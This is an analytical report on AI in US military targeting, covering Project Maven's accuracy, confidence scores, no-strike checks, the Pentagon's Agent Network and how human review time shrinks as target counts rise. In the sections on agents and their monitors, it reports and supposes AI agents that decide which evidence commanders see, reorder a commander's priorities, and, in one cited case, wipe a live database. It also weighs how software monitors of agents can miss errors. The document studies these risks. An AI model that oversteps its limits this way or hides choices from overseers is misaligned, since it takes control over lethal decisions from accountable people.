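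The claim about 20 people has been repeated most widely. Probasco wrote that the corps, with about 20 staff, had matched the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 and is widely seen as the most efficient in US history. She interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, but doesn't explain what "matched" means or how anyone measured it. Whitworth (2025), speaking as the NGA's director in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said the team could "match and even exceed" the old cell. Tech Brew then applied the figure to the war in Iran, writing that AI "apparently" cuts the work to about 20 people.

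An exercise has practice targets and no enemy trying to hide them. The count of 20 also probably leaves out many people, such as those who label the training images, the NGA staff who maintain the models and the company engineers Probasco saw working alongside the soldiers. Maven plausibly saves a lot of labour, but a hundredfold saving is harder to accept without knowing what each cell produced.

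Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". The next page gives a reduction from weeks to hours in the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region. The two figures may describe different tasks, and neither measures how long anyone spent examining a target.

### Intelligence that no analyst has touched

An analyst took part in each of the steps above, but the NGA has begun to send out some products without one. In June 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’: NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says*, Whitworth said his agency was already circulating "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence to readers at the highest levels of government.

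SoylentNews later reported this as a plan for Maven to start sending such products to combatant commands by June 2026. Its report quotes the 2025 speech and treats Whitworth as the director in March 2026, though he had left the agency the previous November. This casts doubt on the date but not on the practice, which Whitworth described as under way a year before the supposed start.

These products carry the label "machine-generated GEOINT" (GEOINT is the agency's term for intelligence from maps and images). The label also shows whether software interpreted the image or only distributed the result. Whitworth said he wanted commanders to have this information so they could ask more questions. He also said that in targeting a model may need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check".

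A label like this would be very useful to the officer approving the strike on the launcher, provided it stays attached to the text it describes. If the analyst copies a sentence from a machine-generated product into the target record without the label, and a language model then works it into a summary, the officer may read it as an experienced colleague's judgement.

### How often the software is right

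Officials publish far more about Maven's speed than about its accuracy. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said that nothing in targeting is more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. He also said that the best measure of a year's progress is how quickly the models reach a conclusion, and that they now took 80% less time. He announced that the agency had accredited two models, but gave no error rate for either.

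In the most useful public comparison, based on tests from around 2024, analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret because the published accounts leave out conditions such as how clear the images were and how long the analysts had.

On those figures, people judge a given image better than software does, but software can find more launchers if it covers more video. Analysts who can watch only a tenth of the video and recognise 84% of the launchers in it will find about 8% of all the launchers, while software that processes all the video and recognises 60% will find 60%. It therefore makes sense for software to search and for people to judge what it finds, as long as they have time to do so.

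The models have probably improved since then. CSIS says that by all accounts Maven performs dramatically better than it did in 2024, and that it speeds up decisions without sacrificing rigour. But CSIS gives no newer error rates, and outsiders can't check the claim about rigour without them.

Any single accuracy figure would also be misleading, because the share of detections that are correct depends on where the software is used. Suppose a model flags nine out of ten launchers and wrongly flags one in a hundred other vehicles. Tarsk's ports contain 10,000 long vehicles, ten of them launchers. The model flags nine launchers and about 100 lorries, so roughly 92% of its yellow boxes are wrong. At a missile base with ten launchers and ten lorries, almost all of the same model's boxes would be correct. A commander who trusted the model in the ports because it had done well at the base would be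 making a serious mistake.

That problem arises even if the model works equally well in both places, which it usually won't. A model learns whatever patterns separated launchers from other objects in its training images, some of which may belong to the background. Maven's training data was weighted towards deserts, where a vehicle tends to have a sharp outline and a clear shadow. Snow or a row of sheds can hide both. A new viewing angle was one reason the Air Force's older target-recognition system failed.

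Manson says the Americans' models weren't adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks at the start of the war. Staff collected more satellite images, including pictures of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv, and had companies retrain the models overnight.

This was impressive work, but a model that changes overnight has error rates that nobody has measured yet. It may now recognise tanks in snow but do worse at something it used to get right. Testing it on images from the same area that were kept out of training can reveal this, but that takes time and requires people to label the images correctly.

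Users can sometimes notice a decline. Probasco reports that soldiers saw the algorithms' performance fall as the weather changed and worked with developers to improve it. In some cases operators switched an algorithm off. They could do this only because they were still comparing the boxes with the pictures. Staff who receive a finished summary would have far less chance of noticing a decline.

### Independent sources

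A long-standing safeguard against a wrong identification is to require a second source. As with the software's options, this helps only if the two sources' errors are independent. A second source that repeats the first makes the identification look better supported in the record without making it more likely to be right.

A single detection can easily be counted as two sources, even when no one misrepresents the information. The drone's detection puts a launcher symbol on the shared map. A naval intelligence officer sees the symbol and mentions a launcher in her report on threats to the convoy. Maven takes in her report, and a language model preparing the target summary treats the detection and the report as two sources that agree, although both rest on the same video frame.

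Software can help with this if each claim keeps a link to the original observation, so that the record shows when two reports came from one sensor. The record should also identify the detection model, since two models trained on the same labelled images are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A drone image and an intercepted order to the launch crew would support each other much better.

It is hard to wait for that second kind of evidence when another aircraft may be 15 minutes away and the convoy is due within the hour. A busy cell will be tempted to accept whatever second report is already on the screen instead. Manson told GZERO Media that the process is moving so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. If the admiral wants an independent source before a strike in a town, she has to say so in advance and accept that some launchers will get away.

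### Age and origin

A target record should carry more than one date to show how old its evidence is. The image may be from March, an analyst may have last examined it in June, and a clerk may have corrected the spelling of the town this morning. If the screen shows only "last updated: today", a seven-month-old image looks current. Moving an archive into a new system can make thousands of old records look current at once.

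How quickly targeting information goes out of date depends on the target. A launcher moving at 50 kilometres an hour can be ten kilometres away 12 minutes after the drone loses it, whereas a bridge stays where it is. A building also stays in place, but its use can change. According to media reports cited by Newsmax, US forces struck an Iranian school in a building that had earlier been a military complex. Whatever went wrong there, an old image of such a building can match a new one perfectly and still mislead analysts about its current use.

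Maven could set a time limit for each kind of evidence, after which the record would have to be checked again before anyone could nominate the target. The limit might be five minutes without sensor coverage for a launcher and a few weeks for a building in a town. The software would have to count from the time a sensor collected the evidence, and edits to the record should not restart the count.

At high volume, thousands of records would expire during a campaign, probably faster than analysts could examine them. The cell would then have to leave those targets alone, find more analysts, or let people renew records in bulk, which would remove the warning without adding any information.

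### Confidence scores

The score beside the yellow box is only useful if it matches how often the model is right. When a model gives a hundred vehicles a score of 0.87, about 87 of them should turn out to be launchers. Engineers call such a model calibrated. Testing calibration requires finding out what the hundred vehicles were, which is often impossible in wartime. A model that was calibrated in the desert may also be badly wrong beside a harbour, for the reasons given above.

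Choosing from the top of a long list makes matters worse. Some lorries score high by accident, because of an odd shadow or a load of pipes on the roof. When a cell has thousands of detections and looks only at those with the highest scores, it selects these lorries along with the real launchers. The top 20 will then tend to contain more mistakes than their scores suggest, even if the model is well calibrated overall.

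A headquarters under pressure is likely to turn the score into a rule, sending forward anything above 0.9 and holding the rest. This is quick and would be a reasonable way to decide which images an analyst sees first, but it is dangerous as a substitute for the analyst. The score measures how closely the pixels resemble launchers in the training images, not whether the vehicle is a decoy, whether its crew is trying to surrender or whether children are playing behind the shed.

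An approving officer would sometimes learn more from a plain note, such as "not tested in snow" or "no checked results from this coast", than from a number like 0.87. Somebody would have to update those notes each time the developers changed the model.

### No-strike lists and public maps

The last comparison is with places that forces must not hit or must treat with special care. Headquarters keep no-strike lists of hospitals, schools, places of worship and similar sites, and Maven can display protected areas on the map. A computer is very good at this comparison because it can check a coordinate against 50,000 entries in an instant, without missing any through fatigue.

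But the comparison covers only what is on the list. A clinic that opened last month may be missing, or may be listed at the coordinates of its owner's office. Families who took shelter in the fish-packing shed last night won't be on any list. A green "no conflict found" tick can mean that the area is safe, or that nobody has surveyed it since the war began.

Public maps can fill some of the gaps because people outside the military make them for their own purposes. Local volunteers and businesses often know that a former barracks is now a school long before a foreign military does. This independence is the main attraction of the automated map check that targeting experts have suggested. But public maps also have gaps, particularly in poor or rural areas, and an enemy who knew about the check could mark a launcher's location as a clinic. If a public map shows a school at a proposed target,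 someone should therefore look at the target again, but a map that shows no school is very weak evidence that none is there.

Someone also has to set the distance at which the software flags a target as too close to a site such as a school. A radius of 20 metres would miss a school whose map marker is at the front gate, 60 metres from the classrooms, while a radius of 500 metres would flag almost every target in a fishing town. If the staff have two minutes for each target, they will get used to clearing flags and could clear one that matters because it looks like the rest.

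The radius should depend on the weapon's effects and on how inaccurate the maps are, and the admiral's lawyers can work through both before the fighting starts. They should also decide who may change the radius, because with 300 flagged nominations in the queue, reducing it from 500 metres to 50 would clear most of them in seconds without anyone having looked at the buildings.

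## Agents that decide what to show commanders and when to ask them

A warning radius on a map determines in advance which targets a person checks a second time, and it stays the same until somebody changes it. An AI agent makes such choices as it works. It decides which reports to open, whether to examine a detection again, and whether to bring any of this to an officer. The Pentagon's main project for putting such agents into battle management is Agent Network, one of the seven projects in the January strategy.

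### What the Pentagon has announced

The Department of War's press release of 25 June 2026, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that "continuously scan" intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The first partners are the US headquarters for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Palantir contributes the command software behind Maven, and the start-up Lumbra contributes software for coordinating agents.

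According to the release, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders stay in charge of every decision. That can be true of strikes but not of everything the agents do, because software that scans continuously has to filter out most of what it scans. Suppose forty vehicles on Tarsk's coast resemble launchers and the agent shows the approving officer options for three. She selects the target, as the department promises, but only from the three vehicles the agent chose.

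MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting", but doesn't define the latter term. It could mean predicting where a launcher will park next or, far more troubling, predicting which people will turn out to be hostile. The article also describes people as having "supervisory roles". Supervisors usually step in when something looks wrong, whereas the press release says commanders make each decision. Both descriptions may be accurate for different tasks.

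The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but two later articles give no test results for Agent Network and name no unit that has used it in an operation. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026), an overview by an events organiser for defence contractors, says that two senior officials review the project every month. In November, Wheatley (2026), in *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI*, reported that Lumbra's agents had reached a top-secret defence network within six months, under an earlier contract with an unnamed intelligence agency.

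Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) cites two views on whether the technology is ready. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each token, or chunk of text, so it will invent answers to tasks that need more. This limit applies to each step, but agents can partly get around it by taking many steps and handing calculations to ordinary programs. Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, says he has seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also points to a company whose agent wiped a live database, and says the danger is a confident agent without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

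### Four judgements that move to the software

An agent that works well could still leave the officer with too little to decide. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Jovana Davidovic (2026), a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that even such agents can't, in some cases, be reconciled with the human judgement that governments say they want. She focuses on data fusion, and her main example is Anduril's Lattice, which combines thousands of sensors and weapons in one picture. She has no evidence that Lattice runs on a language model, and concedes that it is unclear how far armed forces have got in using agents for this work. Her argument is therefore based on what an agent would do in that job, not on a record of failures.

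She takes the appeal of agents seriously. Programmers of older systems had to anticipate what a commander might want to find. With an agent, a commander can say in plain language that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks, and ask which one. The agent might find that three cameras recorded a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, even though nobody had programmed it to look for blue.

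Davidovic attributes this usefulness to four features: initiative, interpretation, goal-directedness and dynamic memory. In her view, each also moves a judgement from a person to the software.

Initiative means that the agent can order another drone pass, try a different analysis, or stop and ask someone, without being told to. In a conventional system, developers fix the confidence level at which the software must consult a person. Davidovic's agent might use a record that tree shade changed the colour of a similar vehicle last time, and proceed without asking at a lower confidence level. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a proposal from Scale AI, Tadross and Jonker (2026) want agents that respond to an anomaly on a crude sensor by sending a better one to check it. This would often save time and prevent mistakes. But the better sensor was presumably in use elsewhere, and under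 this arrangement nobody considers what will now go unobserved there.

Davidovic illustrates interpretation with a convoy. A drone's video shows four vehicles, a ground patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted message about fuel doesn't fit the count. Older software would probably average the figures or discard one. An agent could infer from the disagreement that some trucks may be under cover nearby. It could be right, or the patrol could have miscounted in the dark. The agent's later steps depend on which reading it adopts, and the officer may see only the result. Davidovic adds that this is harder to trace with language models than with older systems, because the same inputs can produce a different reading on another run.

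A goal-directed agent breaks an order into smaller goals and reorders them as things change. An agent told to keep control of the air over a sector might put surveillance first, then switch to interceptions when a new radar track appears. This reordering risks departing from what the commander meant. If the admiral's staff told an agent to keep the channel open, it might move launchers above radars on its list, because destroying a launcher removes a threat today. The admiral had put radars first to keep the fighting out of the towns, so the new list would reverse her decision while still carrying her authority.

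Dynamic memory lets the agent use what it saw earlier. It might raise the threat rating of an area it rated low six hours ago because new radar data resembles a pattern that once came before an ambush. An observer who sees the agent treat two identical lorries differently can't easily tell whether it used relevant earlier data or made a mistake. Memory can also preserve errors. *Losing the Loop*, a two-part essay (Annett and Giordano, 2026), warns of a loop in which commanders judge the effects of an operation through the same data systems that shaped it. If an agent mistook a refrigerated lorry for a launcher and then recorded the wreck as a destroyed launcher, it might be more likely to make the same mistake with the next such lorry.

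### Why a signature may explain very little

At a minimum, Davidovic wants a person's judgement to be a key part of the ordinary explanation of why a strike happened, though she doesn't ask for a person to make every choice.

The officer's approval of the strike beside the fish-packing shed hardly explains why this vehicle was the target. A drone had spotted it, a radio signal seemed to match, and the agent ranked it above two others. The strike would not have happened without her approval, but if the agent had ranked a different vehicle first with an equally convincing summary, she would probably have approved that one instead.

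To show why a final human decision isn't enough, Davidovic describes a police officer who tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near a murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor, acting in good faith, charges an innocent man. An explanation of the mistake would focus on what the officer left out rather than on who signed the papers. Davidovic argues that a commander who reasons from evidence selected by an AI agent is in the prosecutor's position, and that the commander's sign-off is "little more than window-dressing".

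### Three objections

Davidovic answers three objections, and her replies are not equally good.

Critics could say that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. The UN talks on autonomous weapons already allow for judgement before deployment. Davidovic accepts that people need not decide at every step, but replies that once an agent sets its own smaller goals and reinterprets them from memory, neither the developers' intent nor the commander's explains the outcome.

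This is too sweeping. The admiral's orders completely explain why American aircraft were attacking missile launchers, but they explain almost nothing about why the aircraft hit this vehicle rather than the lorry parked next to it. She can leave the agent less to decide, for example by confining it to one harbour and to vehicles that two kinds of sensor have seen. So a commander who exercises judgement in advance can control what sort of thing gets hit and narrow the choice of individual targets, but the agent still makes that choice.

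The next objection is that people could watch the agent as it works. Davidovic answers that no person could follow so many varying steps, so any real overseer would have to be software that interprets what it sees. She is right that nobody could watch everything, but with ten minutes and a readable record, the officer could examine the run that led to one strike in a town without watching the agent dismiss 390 lorries. Davidovic also doubts reviews after the event, but that doubt is weaker still, because investigators can spend weeks on a single run if somebody kept the record.

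The last objection is that a person still makes the final decision on the strike. Davidovic replies with the example of a prosecutor from whom another person hid an alibi. This supports her case less than it first appears to, because the evidence was selected by a human. Prosecutors have always depended on what the police choose to pass on, just as commanders have depended on what their staffs choose to brief. The example shows that whoever selects the evidence largely determines the outcome, but not that an agent selects it worse than a tired staff officer.

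Using an agent does change where the explanation for an omission ends. If the major left out a report, someone can ask him why, and discipline or retrain him. If an agent left it out, the explanation leads to a model that might do something different on the next run, and then to developers who never heard of the fishing town. Davidovic lists several reasons for wanting human judgement, including safety, responsibility and human dignity. Her reply works well if the aim is to hold someone responsible for each choice, but not if the aim is safety alone, because an agent that overlooked fewer alibis than people do would then be an improvement. Finding out whether an agent does so would require comparing what agents and staffs leave out, and the announcements about Agent Network include no such comparison.

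Her practical advice is milder than her argument. She considers banning these agents from data fusion and battle management, but sets the idea aside as unrealistic because armed forces are already adopting them. She leaves open whether a ban would be right. Instead she wants governments to rely less on human judgement as a safeguard where it can't be effective, and to put more into testing, technical limits, and rules on how far a person's judgement may be from the outcome. The first recommendation is risky, because a ministry that hears that human approval doesn't work as a safeguard in some cases may remove the human and keep the agent.

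### Stopping points that the agent can't interpret

Davidovic's proposed technical limits include parts of the controlling software "that do not get interpreted by LLMs". This is probably her most useful idea, but it is easy to get wrong.

As Davidovic points out, even explicit rules about consulting a person don't help much if a language model interprets them. Suppose staff instruct an agent to ask an officer before nominating a target near civilians. The model then has to judge what counts as near, who counts as a civilian, and whether any civilians are there. It may judge well, but the model still decides whether to ask.

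The alternative is a short conventional program that controls access to the nomination list. The agent can propose any target, but the program holds the proposal for an officer if the coordinates lie within 200 metres of a mapped building, if the newest image is more than ten minutes old, or if only one sensor has seen the object. These conditions are cruder than "near civilians", but anyone can read and test them, and they work the same way every time.

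The program also needs its own source of facts. If it reads the number of sensors from a field the agent fills in, the agent still controls the answer. The agent might enter two because it counted both a drone's detection and a report that repeated it. The program should count the original sensor records itself.

If the rules stop 40 proposals a day and an officer needs ten minutes for each, reviewing them takes one person almost seven hours. Reviewing 400 would fill more than eight people's shifts, and staff would again be tempted to shrink the radius. A force can avoid some of this by writing narrow rules and having enough officers to review the proposals they stop. The benefit is that an officer judges what matters, the vehicle and the buildings around it, at a moment that people chose beforehand.

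Army Cyber Command's task-by-task sorting is a related approach. MeriTalk reports that it began in April 2026 with a few roles, and that the command's teams of agents check in every day with human staff, who retrain them if necessary. A daily check suits software that maintains a network, but it would come much too late for the launcher, so the stopping point in that case has to come before the nomination.

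Such a program does nothing about vehicles that the agent never proposes. If the agent dropped the real launcher from its list of candidates, no rule on nominations would prevent that omission.

### Seeing what the agent left out

Catching that mistake requires access to what the agent rejected. Lumbra's software addresses part of the problem with a component that, according to Wheatley, traces every claim an agent makes to the original data, so that an expert can check it before anyone decides. If it works as the company says, the officer could click on "missile launcher" and see the blurred frame behind it.

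But tracing claims wouldn't have helped the prosecutor. A witness did see someone like the suspect, and the suspect did own that type of gun, so every claim in the file would have passed. The file left out the alibi, so there was no claim about it to trace.

The US Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), where it held that prosecutors must find out about evidence favourable to the defendant that the police know of. A similar duty for targeting would require an approving officer to ask what evidence the agent found against approving the target, and require developers to make sure the software can produce it.

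An agent can dismiss more detections than an officer has time to check. If it dismisses 390 of 400, checking each for 30 seconds takes over three hours. Asking the agent for the most important rejections is quick, but the same software would again be choosing what the officer sees. A fixed rule for what to display could work better. For the vehicle by the shed, the screen might always show the two highest-scoring candidates that the agent dropped, any sensor that looked at the vehicle and didn't report a launcher, and a list of the checks that didn't run. The officer could read that in a minute or two.

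Reviewing a random sample of the agent's rejections can show that it repeatedly makes mistakes, but is unlikely to catch a single mistake. If the agent wrongly dismissed one launcher, an analyst who looks at 20 of the 390 rejections has about a 5% chance of finding it. If a tenth of the rejections are wrong, a sample of 20 has roughly an 88% chance of including at least one mistake. Someone away from the immediate fight can do the review, so it needn't delay the strike.

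Access to rejected evidence also depends on who owns the software and what other systems remain. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, warns that relying on commercial suppliers makes it hard for the military to inspect targeting algorithms for hidden biases. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. An officer who doubts the agent's account of the harbour needs another way to see the harbour. If the drone video is available only on the platform where the agent works, she should at least be able to open it without going through the agent.

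### Matching human involvement to the level of autonomy

Even with stopping points and records, someone must still decide how much human involvement each kind of task needs. Annett and Giordano, the National Defense University researchers who worry that commanders will judge only what a system has prioritised, propose a scale for deciding this. The Tarsk examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the software does | What people must do | Tarsk example |
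|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns and recommends | Interpret and validate its output | Lists long vehicles near the harbour |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes courses of action | Question its assumptions and logic | Ranks three ways to strike the launcher |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | Intervene at set points and hold enforced reviews | Moves a drone to look at the shed again |
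| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within defined missions | Build in ethical limits and accountability beforehand | Strikes launchers in an area the admiral approved |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs its own actions in complex settings | Validate it before deployment and limit it by doctrine | Shifts drones along the coast as the battle changes |

Annett and Giordano argue that autonomy isn't dangerous in itself, but that the risk grows when people stop engaging with what the software does. They name passive monitoring as a particular danger at level 3. Their model, Synthesized Command and Control, has compulsory human checkpoints when an operation crosses a defined threshold, outputs that people can understand, and auditable decision logs. They overstate Directive 3000.09 in the first part of the essay, where they write that it requires human involvement in every engagement.

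Agent Network is hard to place on the scale. As advertised, it belongs at level 2 because it gives commanders options. But an agent that redirects a drone to improve one of those options is working at level 3, and the agent could switch between the two levels several times in a minute. A headquarters would have to apply the requirements to each action the agent takes, because a single rating for the whole product would hide the change in level.

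The model has a bigger gap in how it deals with time. Annett and Giordano want deeper human involvement when the risk is high, and would allow more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short. Both conditions apply to the launcher, which is next to people's homes, with a convoy due within the hour. They don't explain which consideration should take priority. In practice, time pressure is likely to, because everyone can see the deadline but may not see the families in the shed. The admiral could settle this beforehand by ordering that human involvement in a strike in a town never be reduced because time is short. She would then have to accept holding the convoy back or losing the launcher.

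At levels 1 and 2, the person is supposed to question the evidence and the reasoning, but Davidovic thinks agents take away the ability to do this. The model includes the requirement but doesn't provide the time or the rejected reports an officer would need to meet it. By levels 4 and 5, people are mostly judging the system's design, so they can no longer notice that a particular vehicle looks like a fish lorry.

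### When software watches the agents

Any headquarters that relies heavily on agents will probably also use software to monitor them, because there will be so many. Potomac Officers Club cites a Breaking Defense report that military and civilian staff created more than 100,000 agents within five weeks of getting a Google tool for building them. These agents are separate from Agent Network, and their work includes analysing images and drafting reports. Checking each one for a minute a day would occupy more than 200 people full-time. A defence official told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, and expected governing them all to be nearly impossible.

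Monitoring software can compare what an agent did with what it was supposed to do and raise an alert when the two differ. Wheatley describes a component of Lumbra's platform that tests agents before use, then evaluates them continuously and enforces rules on what they may do. A monitor could detect that an agent had skipped the check for a second image, or had begun dismissing far more vehicles than it did the day before. It could do this for thousands of runs without delaying any of them.

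The monitor might not detect that the agent had misread the convoy reports, because that requires judging what the reports mean. A monitor that used a language model could attempt that judgement but, like a second model criticising a plan, it might miss the same errors as the first. Davidovic raises a further problem, which is that somebody who supervises a monitoring system is judging whether the agents are performing as expected, not whether the vehicle is a launcher. That person may have no training in recognising launchers and is further from the strike than the officer whose judgement the arrangement was meant to protect.

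She concludes that such supervisors would need different training and different rules of responsibility. They would also need to reach the right person quickly. Suppose that at minute 26 the monitor shows that the agent handling the harbour has been behaving oddly since dawn. The supervisor knows this but knows nothing about the vehicle. The approving officer has the vehicle on her screen and expects to decide in a minute. An alert in a weekly report on software performance can't help her, so it has to appear beside the agent's recommendation. The admiral must also have decided beforehand whether such an alert stops the strike or only adds a warning.

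## Approving a strike and the time it takes

At minute 27 the approving officer has to decide whether an aircraft should attack the vehicle beside the fish-packing shed. Analysts have judged it to be a launcher, and the captain has picked a weapon from the software's list. The approving officer is the last person to consider the identification and the weapon choice together before the order goes out.

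### What the officer has to settle

She needs answers to five questions. Is the vehicle a launcher? Would destroying it now help the operation? How many civilians would the strike probably kill or injure? Is this the right weapon? Does she have the authority to approve the strike?

| Question | Who helps to answer it | What staff can do in advance | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Intelligence officer | Learn which local lorries look like launchers | Whether this vehicle is a launcher |
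| Military purpose | Operations staff | Decide how much launchers matter to the plan | Whether this one can still threaten the convoy |
| Civilian harm | Analysts who estimate damage; lawyer | Model the blast; map homes and protected sites | Who is in the shed now |
| Weapon | Weapons specialists | List the weapons that suit a strike in a town | Which aircraft is close enough |
| Authority | Lawyer; the admiral, who delegates it | Set the thresholds for expected harm | Whether the estimate puts this case above the officer's limit |

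The intelligence officer answers for the identification and should say how sure he is. The lawyer advises on whether the expected harm would be excessive and whether the rules of engagement allow the strike, but doesn't approve it. The approving officer must weigh the harm against the advantage himself. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, an August 2026 paper by Tollast, Sylvia and Savill from the British defence institute RUSI, describes a similar arrangement in Britain. Staff estimate the risk to civilians and reduce it, and then someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk must do so.

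For a coastal radar, staff can do nearly all of this before the war. Because the radar doesn't move, engineers can model the blast without rushing, and a lawyer can spend a morning reviewing the file. On the day of the strike, someone only has to check that nothing has changed. For the launcher, most of the work has to wait until that day.

The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, carries an account of an Australian officer who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike, including 30 for the legal officer. At 02:47 an ally's model recommends the target with a confidence of 0.94. The ally's intelligence cell, whose members the officer has never met, has spent 16 hours studying the target's pattern of life. The officer asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, gets an answer, puts a question to the ally's cell and authorises the strike. It goes as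 planned, and the officer thinks about it for six months.

The officer had only a minute and a half to check whether the 16 hours of study had been done well and whether anything had changed since. That study may still have established the target's identity better than the officer could have.

### Reviewers, minutes and targets

A headquarters can estimate how long its reviewers will have with a simple formula:

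average review time = reviewers × working minutes ÷ targets

Suppose 20 reviewers each work ten hours a day, for a total of 12,000 minutes. They would have 12 minutes per target if there were 1,000 targets a day, and 2.4 minutes if there were 5,000, the number Maven can supposedly process. A real headquarters would be more complicated than this illustration.

The reviewers do different jobs, so the 12 minutes per target are split between them. If 13 reviewers are intelligence officers, four are lawyers and three have the authority to approve strikes, each target gets 7.8 minutes for identification, 2.4 for legal advice and 1.8 for the decision. At 5,000 targets, the approving officer has about 22 seconds for each decision.

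Cases also arrive in bursts, causing delays that a daily average may not show. When a convoy enters the channel, Tarsk's crews may bring out several launchers at once. If five sightings reach one officer together and each needs ten minutes, she will finish the last one after 50 minutes, and that launcher may already have fired.

Preparing targets in advance makes the biggest difference. If 900 of the 1,000 targets come from finished folders and need only a five-minute check for changes, those checks take 4,500 of the reviewers' 12,000 minutes. That leaves 75 minutes for each of the 100 new targets. If 500 of the 1,000 are new, each gets 19 minutes. But preparation isn't always enough. With 5,000 targets, 4,500 of them prepared, the five-minute checks alone would take 22,500 minutes, nearly twice what the reviewers have.

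A shorter review doesn't necessarily involve less thought. If analysis took up only 3% of staff time before Maven, as Drew Cukor estimated, a 12-minute review would have included a little over 20 seconds of it. An officer with all the information on one screen could spend longer than that thinking in a 2.4-minute review. However, some checks take as long as before, such as watching two minutes of drone video at normal speed.

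Plans for NATO depend heavily on this kind of saving. Hart (2025), in *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, recalls that the alliance struggled to handle 20 to 30 targets a day over Libya in 2011. He wants to raise its capacity more than tenfold without adding people. Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal, advises Oracle, which sells cloud computing, and his redesign would require a lot of it. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day.

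NATO's project has a similar aim. In NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Next Generation Targeting Helps NATO Move Faster from Information to Decision* (2026), the project's lead promises to speed up decisions "without replacing judgement". *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas and Nayyar, 2026), a NATO air power handbook, takes the same position on AI in general. The command plans to load the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and legal thresholds into the targeting software so that smaller staffs could validate more targets. If half as many reviewers handled twice as many targets, the 12 minutes for each target would shrink to three. The software would then have to take over three-quarters of the reviewers' work, without creating any new work for them, to keep the quality of review the same.

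### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* (Park, CSIS) reports that US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and Israel more than another 750. The US military's early updates gave slightly lower US totals of 900 after one day, 1,200 after two and 1,700 after three (Jerusalem Post, 2026). By CSIS's count, the US rate settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after the tenth day. The US total for the first month was over 12,300, according to Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026).

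The Americans took their thousand targets for the first 24 hours from a list that US Central Command had kept for years, so the average of one every 86 seconds doesn't prove that nobody looked at them properly. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the normal procedure, relying partly on former military officials. Staff compile the list over decades, military lawyers scrutinise it, and people review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If that final review took one person 30 minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or 50 people working ten hours each, which a large headquarters could plausibly manage.

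The final check may not have been thorough. The compound at Minab where US forces hit a school was probably on the same list.

Targets found during the war take more work, because staff have to identify each one, confirm the identification and plan the attack. Park thinks the campaign slowed partly because the supply of new targets probably fell as the original list ran out, and partly because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. Israel's campaign in Lebanon slowed in a similar way in September 2024. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, reports that the Israeli military announced 1,600 targets in the first 24 hours and 280 on a day later that week.

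At 300 to 500 targets a day, the 20 reviewers in the example would have 24 to 40 minutes for each target, two or three times as long as at 1,000 a day. The later targets may still not have received better scrutiny, because a new target may need several hours of work where a prepared one needs half an hour.

Central Command has also claimed a high rate for targets that turn up during operations. Its former commander, retired Gen. Michael Kurilla, said it had built a system that could "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). If three people spent 15 minutes on each target, reviewing a thousand would take 750 hours of work, or 75 people working ten hours each. A proper review is therefore possible even at this rate, if enough people do it. But Kurilla was describing capacity, and a force can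 have the aircraft and software for a thousand strikes without having 75 reviewers.

Comparisons with older wars need the same care. In Banker's *AI "държи изпити" на бойното поле в Иран* (2026), a Bulgarian magazine article, the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey points out that the coalition against Islamic State struck about 2,000 targets in its first six months. US forces struck as many in Iran in four days, about 45 times the pace. But Iran had air bases and missile depots that analysts had studied for years, whereas Islamic State had far fewer fixed installations and hid among civilians.

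### The Pentagon's account of human control

US officials have consistently said that humans, not AI, make the lethal decisions. Adm. Brad Cooper, who commands the campaign, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a statement broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the “Kill Chain”*. Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", as Lyngaas reports. In *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026), a Central Command spokesman said that AI does the initial screening of incoming data, which frees human analysts for verification and higher-level analysis.

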